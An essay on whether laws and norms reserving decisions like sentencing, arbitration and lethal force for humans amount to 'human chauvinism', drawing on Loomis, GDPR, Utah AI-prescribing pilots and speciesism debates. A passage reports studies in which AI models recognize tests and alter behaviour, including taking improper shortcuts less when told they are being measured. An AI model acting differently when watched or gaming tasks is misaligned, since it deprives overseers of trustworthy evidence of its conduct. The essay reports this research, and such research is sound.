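# Human chauvinism as a charge against reserving decisions for humans

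## What the charge says and where it comes from

Human chauvinism is treating what is not human worse than humans without sufficient justification. Environmental philosophers in the 1970s used the term against ethical theories in which only humans count for their own sake. Critics now make a similar complaint about *reserved decisions*, which are decisions that a law, rule or norm requires a human to make, such as passing a criminal sentence or ordering the use of lethal force. Some people would keep these decisions for humans even if an AI system decided better. To their critics, this looks like bias towards one's own group, comparable to racism or the neglect of animals.

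In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on sentencing with COMPAS, a program that gives judges a risk score for a defendant. The court held that judges may consult the score, but that due process forbids them to make it "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. It feared that a judge who relied heavily on COMPAS might not be giving the defendant an individualized sentence. In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods counts the ruling among many examples of "a bias against robots, algorithms, and other nonhuman deciders". He thinks lawmakers should ask whether an algorithm does better than the method it would replace, but that too often they ask only whether it has flaws.

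Woods uses the words "robophobia" and "bias" rather than "chauvinism", and is concerned with the harm to humans who get a worse bail ruling or a worse diagnosis, whether or not robots deserve fair treatment. Other critics object to sorting agents by kind. *Human supremacy as posthuman risk* (Estrada 2020) attacks "human supremacy", the view that public policy should systematically privilege human interests, and mentions the philosopher Mary Midgley's "human chauvinism" as a similar term. Estrada mainly targets the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, who wrote a paper called "Robots should be slaves", and warns against a politics that classifies agents by type. The charge of human chauvinism against a reserved decision combines the two complaints by claiming that the rule harms people, and does so only because of the kind of thing the decision-maker is.

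### Rules that keep decisions for humans

Such rules vary a good deal in how much they reserve for humans. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, including when the person explicitly consents. It also depends on a distinction between fully and partly automated decisions that is hard to maintain in practice. An official may receive a computer's recommendation but lack the time, context or skill to judge the case independently. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) relays a warning that people in this position often just rubber-stamp the recommendation.

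Arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute have a private person settle it instead of a court, has stricter rules. According to Financier Worldwide's *Machine arbitrators*, French and Peruvian law require an arbitrator to be a natural person with full capacity to exercise civil rights, so a program would be ineligible no matter how good its past rulings were.

The position on lethal force is less settled. US Defense Department rules, as Woods reports them, require weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term, so the rules leave considerable room for machines to make decisions. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons want a stricter rule. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* argues that humans alone should "always and in principle"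 take life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. The paper prefers this argument to one based on the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, in part because better technology might one day meet that duty. A ban based on the paper's preferred argument would still apply if machines became more accurate, which is what a critic like Woods finds objectionable.

### Speciesism and human chauvinism

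The comparison with racism goes back to the psychologist Richard Ryder. Fjellstrom (2002), in *Specifying Speciesism*, credits him with the first use of the word "speciesism", in a 1971 essay. Ryder's argument, reproduced in *Science and Speciesism*, was that "race" and "species" are both vague terms that sort living things largely by physical appearance. He concluded that anyone who thinks it wrong to inflict suffering on innocent humans should, logically, think the same about innocent members of other species. Peter Singer, then a graduate student in philosophy at Oxford, got in touch with Ryder and made the word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Fjellstrom reports that Singer defined speciesism as a biased attitude that favours the interests of one's own kind over those of other species. Singer's later book *Practical Ethics* defines speciesists more precisely, as those who give greater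 weight to their own species' interests when these clash with the interests of another species.

For Singer, speciesism is the fault of giving less weight to an individual's interests because of its species. Richard and Val Routley wanted a wider notion in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979). They define class chauvinism as substantially differential, discriminatory and inferior treatment of items outside a class, "for which there is not sufficient justification". Human chauvinism is the case where the class is humanity. The paper is a work of environmental ethics, and "items" includes things whose interests would be hard to name, such as a wilderness.

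Fjellstrom treats the two terms as interchangeable and would drop "human chauvinism" because in common use it suggests nasty attitudes. That may be good advice for discussing animals, but the terms differ in meaning when applied to machines. A sentencing program may have no interests, in which case nobody can give its interests too little weight, but a rule can still exclude it from a role it would fill well. The Routleys' definition at least leaves room for a complaint about that exclusion.

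Even so, the complaint stretches their idea. They were mainly attacking theories on which non-human things matter only as far as they serve human purposes. They also name a weaker form of chauvinism, the Greater Value Thesis, which always ranks humans higher because of their species but doesn't exclude everything else from moral consideration. Someone who reserves sentencing for humans need not hold either view. They can consistently think that an AI system could have moral claims as strong as anyone's and still should not be a judge, just as they can think this of a ten-year-old child.

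The clause about justification is the most important part of the definition. On the Routleys' account, a justifiable bias in favour of humans is "not a real chauvinism at all", so evidence of bias is not enough to prove the charge. Woods collects a great deal of such evidence, including patients who prefer a human doctor even after hearing that the computer is more effective, and lawyers who avoid document-review software that outperforms them. These findings establish a preference, but proving chauvinism also requires showing that nothing justifies it. Woods accepts that burden and argues that none of the possible explanations for robophobia is good enough to justify it.

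Writers also disagree about whether calling something "speciesism" should imply that it is wrong. Alan Holland, as Fjellstrom notes, uses the word neutrally for favouritism towards humans and defends a mild form of it as just. Fjellstrom objects that nobody would call a harmless partiality racist or sexist, and would keep "speciesism" for opinions that lack intellectual warrant. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has argued against Singer that a person can endorse speciesism without being prejudiced. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends the same conclusion with a different argument, since many philosophers found Kagan's deeply unsatisfactory. The neutral use of "speciesism" is more convenient for judging a rule, because someone can admit the favouritism and then argue about whether it is wrong. Anyone who calls a rule "human chauvinism", by contrast, has already called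 it unjustified and needs to give an argument for that.

### The charge as an argument

Against a given rule, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rule excludes AI from making the decision, however well the AI performs.
2. Only species, or the material of which a decision-maker consists (its substrate), distinguishes those whom the rule excludes from those whom it admits.
3. Neither species nor substrate is morally relevant to who should make the decision.
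4. So the rule is arbitrary: it treats what is not human worse without sufficient justification.

Some rules avoid the charge because it applies only to rules that exclude AI however well it performs. The French requirement that an arbitrator be a natural person clearly does exclude AI in this way. *Loomis* is harder to classify, because the court's worry about individualized sentences might fade if a better program took more of each defendant's circumstances into account. Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions when the person consents.

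The defender of a rule that does shut AI out altogether can either point to some further difference between humans and machines or insist that species itself matters. The moral philosopher James Rachels separated these positions in the debate about animals. In Fjellstrom's account of the distinction, *unqualified* speciesism holds that species membership alone makes a difference to how one should treat an individual, while *qualified* speciesism holds that species goes along with other differences, and that those are what matter. A person who reserves sentencing for humans because only a human can answer for a sentence is giving a qualified defence. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give one too. They reject speciesism but want human judges because only humans can be defendants. Fjellstrom doubts that any philosopher holds the unqualified view, since defenders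 of favouritism can nearly always give a reason. If the same is true of people who reserve decisions for humans, most of the dispute will be about whether humans and machines differ in a way that matters to the decision.

Critics who deny that any such difference matters usually focus on the decision itself. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026) calls this the functionalist objection and argues against it. The objection is that if an AI system can produce a ruling equivalent to a competent human tribunal's, there seems to be no legal reason to care about the source. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), likewise sees no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to remedy. The objection is persuasive for decisions from which people want only the right answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. It is less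 clear that people want only that from a criminal sentence. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* describes adjudication as "a human practice of responsible judgment", and on that view two rulings with identical wording could still differ in a way that matters, because no one took responsibility for one of them.

Making humanity part of what "judge" means does not settle whether only humans should judge. Letters Blogatory's *Yellow alert for arbitration* (2025) comes close to such a definition when it asks whether, if law is "by humans and for humans", it makes any sense to call something else a judge or an arbitrator. The Routleys had met the same move in ethics, where some philosophers defined "value" so that only benefits to humans could have any. They compared it to a club that defends discriminatory membership by citing its own rules, when those rules are what is in dispute. The claim that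 law exists for humans has more substance than a definition, and may well be true, but it concerns whom the law serves, and those people are often not the ones who apply it. Adults, for example, apply custody law, which exists largely for the sake of children.

### Three questions to put to a rule

If definitions will not settle the matter, the defender has to name a feature of humans that justifies the favouritism. The Routleys set three conditions on any such feature:

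1. All properly functioning humans must have it, including infants and young children.
2. No non-human may have it.
3. It must be enough to justify the difference in treatment, without circular reasoning, and with the line falling in the right place.

Rationality is the traditional criterion for admission to what the Routleys call the Moral Club, but they think it fails. If being rational means doing logic and proving theorems, too many humans cannot do it. If it means solving practical problems and fitting actions to goals, many animals qualify, some more easily than many humans. On either reading, they find it unclear why this ability should earn admission when others, such as the ability to mix concrete, would not. They consider mixing concrete a more conspicuous feature of modern society than the use of reason.

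The paper tests more than thirty candidates in this way, from using tools to being able to laugh at oneself, and finds that each fails at least one condition and most fail two or three. The strongest candidate is being morally responsible for one's actions, which the Routleys fault only because some humans, such as infants, lack it.

They were asking who counts morally, which is a different matter from who should decide. Their conditions need some adaptation before they fit judges, arbitrators and commanders, and the following version is an adaptation made here, not one that the Routleys proposed:

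1. Do all the humans whom the rule admits have the feature?
2. Do all the machines that the rule excludes lack it?
3. Does the feature justify excluding them at the price that people pay in worse decisions?

The change makes the defender's task easier in one respect, because fewer humans need to have the feature. Infants count morally but are not allowed to pass sentence, and French law already restricts arbitration to people with full civil capacity. Moral responsibility could therefore be the relevant feature after all. Other proposed features are missing even from some people in this smaller group. A rule that reserves judging for humans does not select for compassion, for example, because a judge who feels none may still sit.

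Reserving decisions for humans has become harder to defend since 1979. AI systems now prove theorems and draw conclusions from arguments, so rationality in the linguistic sense that the Routleys considered no longer separates a judge from the software that the law bars from judging. A rule that is to hold "always and in principle" must also cover machines that nobody has built. The Routleys observed that it is logically possible for a being to differ from humans in anatomy but match them in every morally relevant feature. Defenders of a permanent ban must address that possibility, whereas defenders of a rule that lawmakers will revisit in ten years need only facts about the machines of those ten years. Opponents of autonomous weapons have had a related difficulty in defining the machines they oppose. According to Kahn's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, they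 have struggled to agree on a property that all such weapons have and nothing else has.

The question of how much harm we should accept to keep humans deciding has no direct counterpart in the Routleys' list, though it follows their thinking. They insist that a distinguishing feature must be able to "carry the moral superstructure" that people rest on it. When a decision is reserved for humans, how much the feature must justify depends on how much better the machine is. If human and machine judges did equally well, a fairly modest reason might be enough to keep the humans. If human judges wrongly jailed ten people for every one the machine would have wrongly jailed, the same reason would have to justify nine more wrongful imprisonments.

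## Separating a preference for humans from doubt about the machine

Many people who want human judges would not accept nine more wrongful imprisonments to keep them. They doubt that a machine could judge well, and would accept one that was shown to do so. Other people would keep the human judge even then, and only they are open to the charge of human chauvinism. Anyone assessing a rule therefore has to find out first whether the preference behind it depends on how well the machine performs.

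A simple formula helps. Let *h* be the expected value of the human's decisions and *m* the expected value of the machine's, counting only how good the decisions are and ignoring who makes them. A rule chooses the human whenever *h* + *w* is greater than *m*. The extra term *w* is the weight that the rule gives to having a human decide, in the same units as *h* and *m*. (If *h* could include the value of having a human judge, *w* would have no work to do, because anyone could call the human's decisions better simply for being human.)

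Suppose the units are correct bail rulings out of 1,000, and human judges get 900 right. The table shows who would decide under four values of *w*, for three machines of increasing quality.

| Weight on having a human | Machine gets 905 right | Machine gets 940 right | Machine gets 1,000 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 (reliability only) | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| *w* = 10 (tie-breaker) | Human | Machine | Machine |
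| *w* = 60 (weighted preference) | Human | Human | Machine |
| *w* unlimited (absolute rule) | Human | Human | Human |

If *w* is zero, the rule treats the machine as it would a human candidate with the same record. At 10, being human matters only when the two records are close. Someone who sets *w* at 60 strongly prefers human judges but would accept at most 60 extra wrong rulings per thousand to keep them. If *w* is unlimited, no machine's record is good enough. Campaigners who want humans to take life-and-death decisions "always and in principle" hold this last view.

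Any *w* above zero expresses a *performance-independent preference*, one that remains when people know that the AI decides better. The charge of chauvinism applies only to this preference. Its first premise, that the rule excludes AI however well it performs, is strictly true only if *w* is unlimited, but a critic can make a weaker version of the complaint when *w* is finite. When *w* is 60, a machine that gets 940 rulings right loses the job to a worse human judge because it is a machine. The formula doesn't show whether that is justified.

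### A rule with an exit

A *reliability ground* is a reason to prefer humans that rests on doubt about how well the AI decides and no longer applies once that doubt is gone. A medical pilot programme in Utah shows how a rule can be built on such a ground. Utah ordinarily requires a state licence to practise medicine. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began using an AI system under a temporary waiver to issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne, with severe or complex cases going to a human doctor.

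ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how physicians' control over the prescriptions loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians check a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a doctor. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the company must also meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval.

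The waiver lasts twelve months. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) describes it as regulatory relief only, not an endorsement of the technology. The company sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. In the formula, the state starts with a cautious estimate of *m* and gives the AI more freedom as the evidence improves, and nothing in the published conditions requires a *w* above zero.

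The targets are only a rough guide to *m*. They measure how often the AI agrees with doctors, so an AI that disagreed with them in 6% of cases, and was right each time, would fail. A high score is also easy to get when one answer is very common. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on tools that predict reoffending, gives the example of a group in which fewer than 5% reoffend. A model that never predicts reoffending would be right more than 95% of the time. Similarly, an acne program that always chose the most common cream might score well if doctors nearly always chose it too.

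The adverse-event target also has a statistical limit. If 100 patients have no serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. This is probably good enough for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but it would be much less reassuring for decisions where one error in 200 cases kills somebody.

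Other rules set no level of performance at which a program would qualify. The French rule on arbitrators is one. Another is the *Loomis* limit on risk scores, which Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reads as requiring a human judge in the loop. Article 22 of the GDPR, as Huq quotes it, also has no accuracy condition, so a person could in principle refuse an automated decision that was better than the human one. The right does not apply when a person gives explicit consent, though, so it partly lets people choose their own *w*.

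A rule without an exit works as if *w* were unlimited while it is in force, but its supporters may still care only about reliability. Lawmakers sometimes prefer a flat ban because it is simple to apply, and trust their successors to repeal it when the facts change. The people who drafted the French requirement may not have been thinking of software at all. In such cases, the charge of chauvinism may apply to the rule as written but not to its drafters, and the obvious remedy is to add an exit.

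Huq's proposal comes close to setting *w* at zero. Huq examines four possible justifications for a general right to a human decision, including accuracy and the individual's interest in taking part, and finds none of them sufficient. Huq argues instead for a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", but would still keep machines away from decisions where there is nothing suitable for them to predict and from those that call for morally charged judgments. The first exception is about reliability. The second could be too, if machines handle such judgments badly, but anyone who kept it after machines had learned to handle them well would need another reason.

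### Keeping a decision that nobody can check

Doctors in Utah can compare the AI's prescriptions with what they would have prescribed. Many reserved decisions can't be checked as well, which gives defenders of human decision-makers an argument that doesn't depend on *w*. On this argument, people should hand over a decision only when they have good evidence that the AI would decide better. Nobody has that evidence yet for many decisions, so humans should keep those for now.

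The claim about missing evidence is credible for criminal courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons between algorithms and judges are hard to do well and have given mixed results. Experiments can set both the same task, but they provide less information than a real judge has, which may include signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. Studies of actual cases are more realistic, but when a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have turned up for trial.

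The tools predict moderately well. One common measure gives 0.5 to a tool that ranks people by risk no better than guessing and 1 to a perfect one. Six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, scored between 0.64 and 0.73 in a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss. A tool with such a score could do better or worse than a judge. Few validation studies report even statistical calibration, which means that about 10% of the people a tool gives a 10% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Huq's broader idea of calibration includes due process, privacy and equality. Bail is also one of the easier decisions to study, since a defendant either appears in court or doesn't. It is much harder to say whether a legal opinion was correct or an award of damages appropriate.

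A critic can fairly answer that nobody has verified the human judges either, since missing outcomes hide their mistakes as well as the machine's. With *w* at zero, the formula favours the machine whenever the best estimate of *m* is higher than *h*, however rough that estimate is, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to choose the human. A defender who resolves every doubt in favour of the human is using a small positive *w* without admitting it.

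The burden of proof can fall on the machine for reasons that have nothing to do with species. One system may decide every case in a state, so a single flaw could affect thousands of cases before anyone noticed. Human judges also make mistakes, but they don't all make the same ones. Handing over a decision may also be hard to undo once the people who used to make it have lost the skill or the job. When a change is hard to reverse and better evidence is expected, waiting can be worth more than a small expected gain now. The same reasoning would count against replacing experienced judges with an untried group of humans.

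Research on how AI models behave in tests strengthens the argument. Testing before use is the obvious way to estimate *m*, but good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of good conduct in use than it looks. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published by OpenAI, report that models often recognize a test, speculate about its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a short and tentative experiment, one recent model took improper shortcuts far less often when its instructions mentioned that the exercise measured behaviour.

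The evidence doesn't show that AI systems are generally worse than their test results suggest. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested didn't significantly change its performance, but telling it what the test was for changed it substantially. Tests can therefore mislead in either direction, which makes *m* less certain without showing that it is lower. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment alongside fixed tests and acknowledges that each method has shortcomings.

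These findings also don't apply to every machine that a rule might exclude, because they concern language models that carry out long tasks. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most of the risk tools now in use worldwide appear to be older statistical models, with inputs such as age and criminal history. Such a formula gives the same score whether or not anyone is testing it, so someone who opposes it as unreliable needs other evidence, such as its modest predictive power.

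Performance can also differ between testing and use for more ordinary reasons. In January 2026 Utah began an earlier pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals. A state spokesperson told Axios that the AI had matched doctors in more than 99% of cases in the company's data (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). During the first five months of live use, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The live sample was small and its cases differed from those in the earlier data, so the drop may not mean much. Even so, a state relying only on the earlier figure would have expected about one disagreement per hundred cases rather than the nine that occurred.

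A lack of evidence from real use is a better reason for supervised trials than for a ban. People can get some of that evidence by letting the AI decide under close review, or by recording what it would have decided while a human's decision takes effect. A rule that forbids even these trials prevents people from gathering the evidence its defenders say is missing. Trials won't always settle the matter. With lethal force, the only acceptable trial may be to record what the AI would have decided, and humans could then have good reason to keep the decision for a long time.

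### Telling a doubt from a pretext

Critics may suspect that no trial would be enough. A person who responds to each improvement by saying that the machine is still not reliable will choose exactly as someone with an unlimited *w* would. Their preference for humans appears instead as an estimate of *m* that no evidence can raise. The patients in Woods's evidence who insisted on a human doctor may be an example, although some of them may not have believed what they heard about the computer.

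In a starker case that Huq mentions, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure in 2018 and dropped a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human decisions and found far fewer. The program's measured performance can't explain that choice, but distrust of the people reporting that performance might.

The charge of pretext applies to people who cite safety but would still want humans to decide if the machine became safe. It does not apply to people who say openly that humans should decide regardless of the machine's record, though they still need to justify their *w*.

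One sign of a real doubt is a threshold stated in advance. Nolla's pilot has one, whatever its weaknesses as a measure. The position of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) is harder to classify. In a letter of April 20, 2026, the board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Its reasons were mostly about reliability. It argued that each renewal calls for a fresh clinical look at doses, side effects and drug interactions, and that a patient whom nobody reassesses may stay on the wrong treatment for years. But the board named no result that would satisfy it.

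The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and that the AI would have to show consistent safety before this changed. Officials could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also invited the board to examine the figures on how often the AI and the physicians agreed.

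On this evidence, it would be unfair to call the board's letter a pretext. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live, asked for a suspension "pending further discussion", and said it wanted to find safe ways to use AI. People can have honest doubts before they have worked out what would remove them. The board's response to the figures will be better evidence of its motives than its opening position was. A state official told KSL that board members helped develop the later acne pilot, which suggests that at least some of them are open to persuasion.

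An objection can also combine doubt about the machine with a principled preference for humans. The Utah Academy of Family Physicians, quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), complained that the state was going ahead without "the necessary guardrails" and without understanding that "human involvement is still necessary". Better safeguards would answer the first complaint. The second may be answerable too, but only if "still" means that human involvement is necessary for now rather than always.

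A review date is useful where nobody can yet name a threshold, because it obliges people to look at the evidence again. Its effect depends on which side has to act when the date arrives. Nolla's permission runs out after twelve months unless the state extends it, so inaction returns the decision to humans, which is sensible for a new technology. If people say their only objection is reliability, a ban that lapsed unless lawmakers renewed it would be a stronger sign of good faith, because they would regularly have to show that the objection still held.

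Thresholds and review dates can both be shams if no human could meet the standard. A ban on AI surgeons until they have no serious complications would never end, and human surgeons would fail the same test. The remaining sign of honest doubt is therefore equal scrutiny of human error. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) cites experts, including Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, who come close to this when they ask that AI prescribers meet standards comparable to those for human doctors. Nolla's first stage could supply some of the necessary evidence, because two physicians review each prescription independently and the state could measure how often they agree. If they agreed 90% of the time, it would be hard to justify demanding 95% from the AI.

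## Asking who would be wronged, and whether the comparison with speciesism holds

Suppose an AI system has passed every fair test, and the people who want a human judge accept that it decides better. Their preference could still be harmless. Someone who buys a slightly leaky handmade mug instead of a sound factory one also prefers human work to better machine work, and nobody calls that bigotry. A critic has to show that wanting a human judge is more like racism than like buying the mug, and the obvious way to do that is to find someone the preference wrongs.

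In *What Is Speciesism?* (2010), the philosopher Oscar Horta defines discrimination as treating or considering someone in a way that is unjustifiably disadvantageous compared with someone else. Speciesism is then discrimination against those who don't belong to a certain species. A defender can't escape the charge of speciesism just by giving a reason other than species, because the reason also has to be sound. In Horta's example, a Ku Klux Klan member says he objects to other people's culture because it is less developed, but most people would still call him a racist.

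Discrimination in this sense doesn't require harm. Horta mentions "epistemic discrimination", in which people disregard someone's opinions just because they are hers, even if this has no effect on her. Ignoring a machine's better rulings would fit this description only if the machine were someone who could hold opinions. Horta doubts that even a species can have interests, since a species as such can't suffer, fare well or prefer anything. The same is true of a thermometer, so ignoring its readings doesn't wrong it.

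### Interests and authority

Speciesism, in Singer's sense, discounts the interests of other species, whereas reserving a decision for humans withholds authority, the power to make decisions that bind other people. A person can do one without the other. Someone might count a pig's pain as heavily as similar pain in a human and still not want pigs to have that authority.

Equal consideration of interests doesn't require identical treatment. Horta compares two equally ill patients, one with liver disease and one with heart disease, who have the same claim on their doctors but need different treatments. In the same way, equal consideration gives a pig a claim to whatever serves its interests, which would not include being made a judge.

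Children are a more familiar case. Cushing points out in *Against "Humanism"* (2003) that babies have rights without having duties, but that some rights, such as being in charge of dangerous machinery, depend on being able to act morally. Cushing does not defend human privilege, and argues that killing E.T., the intelligent alien of the film, would be murder. So a person can reject speciesism outright and still restrict who may operate dangerous machinery.

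The law already separates legal status from the authority to decide. Courts can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, but no one concluded from this that ships or rivers should judge cases. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart, so that an AI could have, for example, "sanctionability without suffrage".

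These examples have a weakness: pigs, babies and rivers would all be terrible judges, while the machine in question would be a better judge than the humans. Children also grow up, so their exclusion ends. MINT Research's *AI Welfare* notes that a related comparison, between training an AI and educating a child, has this limit because we may never choose to set the AI free.

Jury service is a closer parallel. American courts let only citizens sit on juries. A foreigner who has lived in the country for thirty years can't serve, even if she would weigh evidence better than most jurors. But if someone robs her, the court must take her loss as seriously as anyone else's. A rule can therefore withhold authority from an able person without discounting her interests.

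A rule that only withholds authority can still be unfair. Countries that barred women from becoming judges wronged them, however well the courts protected women's safety and property. A critic could therefore compare reserved decisions with sexism instead of speciesism, since sexism often worked by keeping people out of offices. But women had a claim to be considered for those offices because they were the equals of the men who held them and had to live under those men's rulings. Whether an AI has a similar claim depends on what kind of thing it is.

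### What an AI would need to have a complaint

Only a *moral patient*, a being that others can wrong, can have a complaint of its own. To object to a reserved decision, an AI would also need an interest in making that decision, and being a moral patient doesn't guarantee that interest. An AI that could suffer would have an interest in not suffering, but it might gain nothing from sentencing burglars and might even dislike the work. But its failure to ask for the job wouldn't prove that it had no claim. Its makers could have trained it not to ask, and societies that taught women not to want careers still wronged them.

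People disagree sharply about whether any AI is a moral patient. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, says flatly that none is. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, argues that consciousness probably arises only in living things, which must work to keep themselves alive. He also objects to treating what an AI says about itself as evidence. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document, its constitution, which says of Claude's moral status that "the issue is live enough to warrant caution". Suleyman thinks that when Claude then expresses uncertainty about the matter, it is only repeating its training. The philosopher Thomas Nagel also dismisses the possibility of conscious chatbots, according to Sandle (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence conscious?*

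Others think the possibility is serious. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) appeals to global workspace theory, a leading scientific theory that consciousness consists, roughly, in sharing information widely across a mind. The paper argues that anyone who gives this theory even modest credence should give some probability to consciousness in an AI with that structure. It acknowledges that biological theories rule this out. It also cites a 2020 survey in which about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards accepting consciousness in future AI systems, while 22% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. The question was about future systems, so the answers tell us little about any particular one. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes experts as divided on whether AI deserves moral consideration and what form it should take.

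Some philosophers think an AI could matter without being conscious. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) suggests looking at whether a system maintains and revises its commitments in response to reasons, rather than merely following instructions. If it does, it may have interests of its own. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) go further and argue that an AI without feelings could in principle be a person. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person is anyone with a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue a view of what is good in life, and they argue that neither capacity requires feelings. They don't believe today's systems have these capacities.

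The critic needs something close to the view that an AI is an artificial person. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* describes a more modest view, on which people can take an AI's interests into account without giving it full moral status or giving up the ability to shut it down or correct it. If that is right, people may presumably also decline to make an AI a judge. An artificial person would have much stronger claims, including a claim to take part in politics.

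Even among persons, equal standing doesn't mean equal fitness for office. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Rawls's example of a citizen with a special talent for applying principles of justice, who may be better suited to a post that demands impartiality but still has the same standing as everyone else. This point usually supports restricting an office, but here it supports the critic, because the AI is supposed to be the better judge. Permanently barring an artificial person from the bench would look a lot like barring women, though it might not be quite the same, since artificial persons could copy themselves, merge and live indefinitely. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think such differences make it a mistake simply to give them the same rights and duties as humans.

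The claim that reserving a decision for humans wrongs the AI is therefore weak for machines that exist now. It is a more serious objection to the view that humans should decide "always and in principle", because that rule would also apply to artificial persons if people ever made them.

### The people who get worse decisions

Woods's complaint about bad bail rulings and missed diagnoses doesn't depend on any theory of machine minds. In the earlier bail example, a state that passes over the machine that gets 940 of 1,000 rulings right accepts 40 extra mistakes. Some of these mistakes jail people who would have turned up for trial, and others release people who go on to hurt somebody.

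"Speciesism" is the wrong word for what happens to these victims, because they are all human and nobody discounts their interests because of their species. Nepotism is a better comparison. A mayor who gives a hospital post to a less able nephew wrongs the other candidates and the patients. If the best candidate had been a machine with no interests, the patients would still be wronged.

A worse decision doesn't always wrong the person who gets it. Courts could make fewer mistakes if every trial lasted a year, but hardly anyone thinks they owe us year-long trials. The complaint is strong when an official who owes people a good decision imposes a worse one on them without a good enough reason. A defender of human judges will say there is such a reason, and the critic has to show that it is too weak to justify the number of mistakes.

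Who the mistakes affect matters as well as how many there are, because the machine may make them about different people than the human judges do. Suppose 20 of its 60 errors are in cases the human judges would have got right. Changing to the machine then helps 60 people and hurts 20. If nobody can tell in advance who the 20 will be, every defendant has reason to prefer the machine. But if they all come from one neighbourhood, its residents may reasonably want to keep the human judges. The overall accuracy figure wouldn't show that these errors were concentrated there.

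Consent also makes a difference. Two merchants might choose a human arbitrator to settle their dispute, knowing that a program would do it better. Nobody else is worse off, and the program has no interests. Their choice may be irrational, or it may be like buying the mug, but it isn't unjust, because nobody has a complaint. A critic might still call it chauvinism under the Routleys' definition, which covers things without interests, but it would be hard to say why anyone should mind. If both merchants want the program and the law forces them to use a human, they do have a complaint.

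### The patient who refuses the better surgeon

The comparison with racism is most persuasive in a case like this. A white patient needs a heart operation and can choose between two surgeons. Of every 100 similar patients, 2 die under the black surgeon and 4 under the white one. The patient knows this but insists on the white surgeon because of race. This performance-independent preference is plainly racist. Insisting on a human surgeon over a better robot seems to differ only in the kind of surgeon the patient rejects.

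The refusal first of all insults the surgeon. *Dealing with Racist Patients* (Paul-Emile, Smith and colleagues, 2016) describes a man with heart failure who arrives at an emergency department at 3 a.m. and rejects a black physician in abusive terms. She is offended, but she can't treat him against his will. He would have wronged her even if the next doctor had been more skilled, because he treated her as an inferior. The wrong is worse because so many others have treated black people that way. Nobody can insult a robot that is not a moral patient, so this part of the case applies to a robot only if the critic can show that it is one.

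The patient's risk of dying rises by two percentage points whether the surgeon he turns down is a black woman or a machine, so the harm to him is the same. But he accepts that risk for himself, and a competent adult may refuse an operation altogether. His foolishness about his own risk is not an injustice to anyone else, except perhaps people who depend on him.

The case is different when an institution adopts the preference as policy. The Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered such a policy in *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010). An Indiana nursing home gave Brenda Chaney, a black nursing assistant, daily written notice that one resident "Prefers No Black CNAs" (certified nursing assistants). On the evidence before the court, Chaney once found this resident on the floor, too weak to stand, and had to search the building for a white colleague to help her. Chaney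 often left work in tears, and co-workers kept reminding her which residents were off limits.

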